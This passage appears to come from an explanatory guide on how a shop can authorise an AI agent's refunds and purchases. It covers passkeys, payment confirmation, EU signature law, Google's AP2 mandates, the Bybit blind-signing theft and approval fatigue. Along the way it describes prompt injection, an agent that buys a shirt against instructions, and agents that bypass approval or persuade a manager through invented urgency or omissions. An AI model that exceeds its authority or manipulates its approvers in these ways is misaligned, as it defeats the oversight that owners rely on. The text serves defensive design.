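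The shop therefore needs the manager's approval before the €120 refund and a receipt from the provider or a bank afterwards. Both should include the same order, amount and card. Otherwise the agent could pair the approval for one refund with the receipt for another.

### What happens in a passkey signature

A manager who approves refunds on a website can sign with a passkey, which many sites now offer in place of a password. Passkeys follow WebAuthn, a standard set by the World Wide Web Consortium. The standard's latest version, *Web Authentication*, is dated 25 August 2026.

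Before the first approval, the manager's phone generates a key pair for the shop's approval site. The site stores the public key, and the phone keeps the private key in protected storage. Each signature then takes six steps:

1. The site's server sends the browser a challenge, which is a nonce such as 60218845.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the site's address, and hashes it.
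3. The phone looks for a key that belongs to this site and stops if it has none.
4. The phone asks the manager for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. The phone signs some data of its own together with the browser's hash.
6. The server checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the ones it expects.

The signature in step 5 is

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

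where C is the browser's record and A is the phone's data. A contains a hash of the site's name, a counter, and flags that show whether somebody was present and whether the phone verified who it was.

The third step protects the manager from fake websites, because the phone has no key for a misspelt address even if the manager doesn't notice the misspelling. The flags matter because they distinguish a touch, which shows only that somebody was there, from a fingerprint or PIN, which ties the signature to a person the phone recognises. The phone checks the fingerprint or PIN itself and sends the site only the result.

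W3C also allows the key to be kept in ordinary software on a general-purpose computer. An agent that controls such a computer might be able to sign without the manager, so the shop should require a separate device, such as a phone or a USB security key. Many passkeys synchronise across a person's devices, in which case the signature doesn't show which device made it.

Passkeys, like many of the receipts described earlier, often use P-256 or Ed25519, which the recent cryptographic findings may have weakened. The standard also supports RSA, but some devices don't.

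### What the signature leaves out

Neither A nor C refers to €120, order 5518 or the customer's card. The signature shows that the manager used the key on the shop's site in response to a particular challenge. It doesn't show what was on the screen, and just logging in would produce the same kind of signature.

Many sites ask for a passkey once and then keep the user logged in for hours. An agent working in that browser could press "approve" without a new signature. The shop should therefore require a new signature for every refund that needs approval.

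It can also record which refund each challenge belongs to, for example that 60218845 is for the €120 refund on order 5518. This is enough for the shop's own checks, but an outside auditor would have to trust that nobody had edited the list afterwards.

Putting the refund's details in the challenge would remove that doubt. However, W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) gives three reasons not to do this with payments: the challenge is meant to prevent replays, every bank would have to invent its own format, and no rule makes the browser show the user what the challenge contains. Because of the third, a manager could sign the correct details without seeing them.

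### Adding the payee and the amount

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) extends passkeys to solve this problem for online payments. The browser displays the payment in its own window, which the merchant's website can't alter, and adds these details to the record that the passkey signs:

- the payee's name or web address
- the amount and currency
- the card or account
- the website that asked for the payment

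The customer's bank checks the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it is about to make. If a merchant showed €12 and then charged €120, the amounts wouldn't match. EU payment rules similarly require an authentication code for most online payments that is valid only for a specific amount and payee.

SPC can also add a second signature, made with a key that the browser keeps on one device. This helps banks that need evidence of which device the customer used, since a synchronised passkey can't provide it.

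The July version is still a draft, and W3C requires two independent browsers to support it before it can advance. It covers payments to merchants but not refunds, so a shop that wanted the same protection for refunds would have to build its own approval screen and signed format.

### Qualified signatures in EU law

A passkey signature has no special status in court. The EU's eIDAS regulation, which also governs registered delivery, gives the strongest legal effect to a qualified electronic signature. It distinguishes three levels:

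| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic data that someone uses to sign, such as a typed name |
| Advanced | A link to one identifiable person, a key under that person's control, and a way to detect later changes to the document |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider |

As with registered delivery, a court can't reject any of these merely for being electronic. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and every EU country must recognise it. National law determines how much the signature proves. In Germany, for example, a court treats a validly signed document as genuine unless the other side presents facts that raise serious doubt that the named person issued it.

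Only a human being can make a qualified signature, so the shop's agent can't have one. A company can use an electronic seal, which identifies the company as the source of a document, and software can apply the seal automatically. A seal on a refund approval would show that the approval came from the shop. If an employee must make the decision, the shop needs that employee's signature. A qualified signature, like a certified email, doesn't show that the document's contents are true.

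eIDAS also addresses what the signer sees. A certified device must not alter the data or prevent the signer from viewing it before signing. It doesn't have to display the data itself, so the manager may be reading the document on a computer that the agent controls.

### Google's mandates for purchases by agents

An agent that shops for its owner often buys when the owner is away, so nobody can approve the final basket. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such purchases in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and PayPal. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is continuing work on AP2 as a standard.

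AP2 relies on signed statements called mandates. Suppose the shop needs 20 spare pumps and will pay at most €600. The manager signs two "open" mandates that set the limits. When the agent finds the pumps, it signs two "closed" mandates for the actual purchase:

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs if the manager is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | The manager | The seller |
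| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | The manager | The card provider and the payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The final basket, signed by the seller, and its hash | The agent | The seller |
| Closed payment | The payee, the exact amount, the card and the basket's hash | The agent | The card provider and the payment processor |

If the manager is present, they sign the two closed mandates directly, so the open ones are unnecessary. The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for the request, the basket and the payment.

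Both closed mandates contain the hash of the signed basket, so nobody can use the payment mandate for the pumps to pay for something else. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief would need the agent's private key to use them.

After the purchase, the seller and the payment processor each sign a receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of a closed mandate and records success or an error. AP2 keeps authorisation and completion in separate documents. If the purchase succeeds, the seller's receipt includes an order number, but it does not prove that the pumps will be delivered.

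AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads changes what it does. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. The manager has to approve the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. A manipulated agent could still choose poor, overpriced pumps, but it couldn't spend more than €600 on them.

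That spending limit depends on the checks that enforce it. The documentation forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases at once, but it only allows card providers and payment processors to reject such purchases and doesn't require them to. If the agent might be an attacker, the rule shouldn't depend on its cooperation. The units are also confusing, because the documentation defines the limit in cents and one example writes $200 as 20000, but another gives a limit of 100.50.

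AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the manager's consent and sign the mandate with its own key, so the signature may not be the manager's. A shop that distrusts that company gains little from such a mandate, because the company could have signed it without asking anyone.

### A purchase that nobody approved

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

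An agent can complete a purchase despite being told not to buy, because the person may have given its software access to the account weeks earlier. The retailer sees that the access is valid but doesn't see the instruction, which stays with the agent's provider. Luitel proposes a signed record of each task's limits and a random reference that every company involved attaches to its own records. The retailer would check the limits before completing the sale.

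The article says that Google's system, AP2, meets some of these requirements but doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. This criticism is narrower than the headline, which claims that the system is no help with a purchase the user didn't approve.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* contradicts Luitel's headline. The seller must receive a valid mandate before completing a sale and must check the basket against the owner's limits, so a seller following these rules would refuse to sell the shirt. But it confirms his narrower points, because it leaves dispute resolution and record storage out of its scope. The checks also don't help if the agent buys from a seller that doesn't use AP2, for example with a card saved on the seller's website.

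Limits outside the model can work for refunds too. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could make refunds of less than $25. The system allowed a refund of $18 and stopped one of $40. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, but a shop can easily test a fixed limit.

### What you see is what you sign

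A signature records a person's decision only if the person saw what the key signed. Cryptographers have called this requirement "what you see is what you sign" since the 1990s. The screen must show the same data that the device signs, the data must be in a form the person can understand, and an attacker must not control the screen.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows what can happen when these conditions are not met. Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. Several people had to sign each transfer out of the wallet, each using a hardware device that held their key. They prepared and reviewed transfers on the website of Safe{Wallet}, another company's service.

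The attackers had compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to change the website's code. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer, the website showed them the transfer they expected but sent different data to their devices for signing. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* explains that the signed transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied.

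Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK, he said that the web address was correct and that all the signers had seen the right details on the page, but that he hadn't checked the transaction on his device's own screen. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) reports that he thought the transaction was routine and learned of the theft from a phone call about 30 minutes later.

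Nobody forged a signature or stole a signer's key in the Bybit hack, so every cryptographic check passed. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Other estimates put the loss at $1.4 billion or $1.46 billion.

Having multiple signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same web page, much as Parmalat's two auditors relied on the same forged letter. Another signer would have helped only by checking the data somewhere else. The devices offered such a check, but it was hard to use. Wallets often show transactions in a machine-readable form that is accurate but means little to most people (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). People in the industry call approving such data "blind signing".

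### What changed after the theft

Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said a week later that the Safe{Wallet} team had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. It also said that outside researchers had found no weakness in the wallet's contracts or the website's source code. This is consistent with the theft, since the attackers had changed the code the website delivered. The research firm Four Pillars lists further changes, including better detection of malicious transactions and planned tools for checking a transaction independently.

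The exchange Bybit reports nine security audits and more than 50 new measures in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). Security experts now supervise the entire signing process. Bybit also splits its keys between several parties and uses hardware security modules more. The supervision addresses what went wrong in February, provided the supervisors don't rely on the same screen as the signers. Splitting the keys wouldn't have prevented the February theft, because the attackers didn't need to steal a key.

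Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computers used only for signing, restrictions on where money can go, and a delay before it moves. A list of permitted destinations doesn't depend on anyone reading a screen correctly. A delay helps only if someone examines the pending transaction before it goes through. Bybit noticed the theft because the money was gone, so it would not have had that warning during a delay.

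In May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation and several wallet companies launched Clear Signing, an open standard for describing in plain language what a transaction does. Anyone can submit a description to a public registry, reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. A signer in Zhou's position might then read that a transaction would hand over control of the wallet, instead of seeing the string of code that Zhou's device showed.

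Four Pillars points out that the standard doesn't guarantee safety and that its coverage depends on who chooses to take part. A wrong description would mislead signers just as the false web page did. The description also has to appear on a device the attacker doesn't control, because clearer wording doesn't help if the same compromised computer displays both the transaction and its description.

The shop's approval screen has the same weakness if the agent writes the summary. Ordinary software should instead take the amount, card and order number from the refund pending at the payment provider and show them on the manager's phone. The provider should then issue exactly that refund, so the agent can't change it after approval.

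### How often people say yes

Even an accurate screen is useless if the manager doesn't read it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge that, we would need to know how many harmful requests they approved.

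In Anthropic's figures from February, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

Older research on computer warnings shows how attention fades:

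- Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested when they installed it.
- Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's.
- Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2015 while showing them repeated warnings. The response in visual areas fell sharply after the second viewing, and it fell less if the warning's appearance kept changing.
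- Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

Some of those decisions were right, since many drug alerts don't apply to the patient. But people who see frequent false alarms learn that saying yes is safe. The difference between Chrome and Firefox suggests that design can help, although the two browsers also had different users. None of these studies tested managers approving refunds, so their rates don't apply directly, but there is no obvious reason why managers would pay closer attention to refund requests.

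An automatic check reviews the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Anthropic responded to the 93% figure by adding a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. In Anthropic's own test, the second model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. That error rate is too high for approving large payments.

### Persuading or impersonating the signer

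An attentive manager can still approve the wrong thing because the request seems justified. The agent may write that the customer is about to sue, or leave out that it refunded the same order in March. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Today's models are far more capable, and an agent that works with a manager every day has much more information about that manager.

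An attacker may pose as someone the signer trusts. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were AI-generated. The employee was authorized to make the payments, so a check of the employee's identity would have passed.

An attacker can also get approval by asking repeatedly. In 2022, an intruder with a stolen password sent an Uber contractor login requests until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft and others have since made users type a number from the login screen into their phone, which prevents an absent-minded tap but doesn't stop an attacker who has talked the user into approving.

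An impostor can also get a genuine key by persuading a company's help desk to register a new phone in the manager's name. The impostor could then make valid signatures as the manager. Registering a new device therefore needs an identity check at least as strong as the one for approving a large refund.

A signer who has a second source of information is harder to fool. A manager can call the customer or a colleague on a number the shop already had and look up earlier refunds without the agent's help. A rule that urgent requests take longer also removes the benefit of inventing urgency, though it will annoy some customers with real emergencies.

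### Where approval is worth the manager's time

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a month, 20 of them above €500, and the manager has one hour a month for approvals. The manager would have 3.6 seconds to review each refund, but reviewing only the 20 large ones would leave three minutes for each, enough to read the complaint and check the order.

The odds formula shows how much this attention strengthens an approval as evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the odds of a proposed refund being correct start at 19 to 1. A hurried manager approves 99% of the correct refunds and 90% of the wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and raises them to about 21 to 1. If a careful manager approves 95% of the correct refunds and 10% of the wrong ones, an approval raises the odds to about 180 to 1.

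Routine approval can make matters worse, because the shop may relax its other checks once a person has signed, and the manager may take the blame for a mistake that nobody could have spotted in 3.6 seconds. Neely argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but that formal records of authority are needed when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. Even when an agent spends money, a signature for every €15 refund would add little, and the shop would benefit more from setting a fixed limit, comparing each refund with the original order and checking a random sample afterwards.

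The limit has to apply to the total refunded as well as to each refund, or an agent could split €600 into six refunds of €100. AP2's budget rule does this by adding each purchase to earlier ones under the same mandate. Ordinary software should keep the running total where the agent can't change it.

The case for human approval is much stronger for rare and costly actions. The manager has time to investigate, may know things that the agent doesn't, and can refuse an action that has passed every automatic rule. But a high value doesn't guarantee attention. Several people signed Bybit's transfer of about $1.5 billion, which seemed routine to them.

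If the shop lets its agent propose a €50,000 payment, the manager should look up the supplier's bank details in the shop's own records and type the amount and the last digits of the account number into a separate device. Typing takes more effort than pressing "approve", and software can compare the entries with the payment before releasing it. This check doesn't protect the shop if the manager copies both figures from the agent's message.
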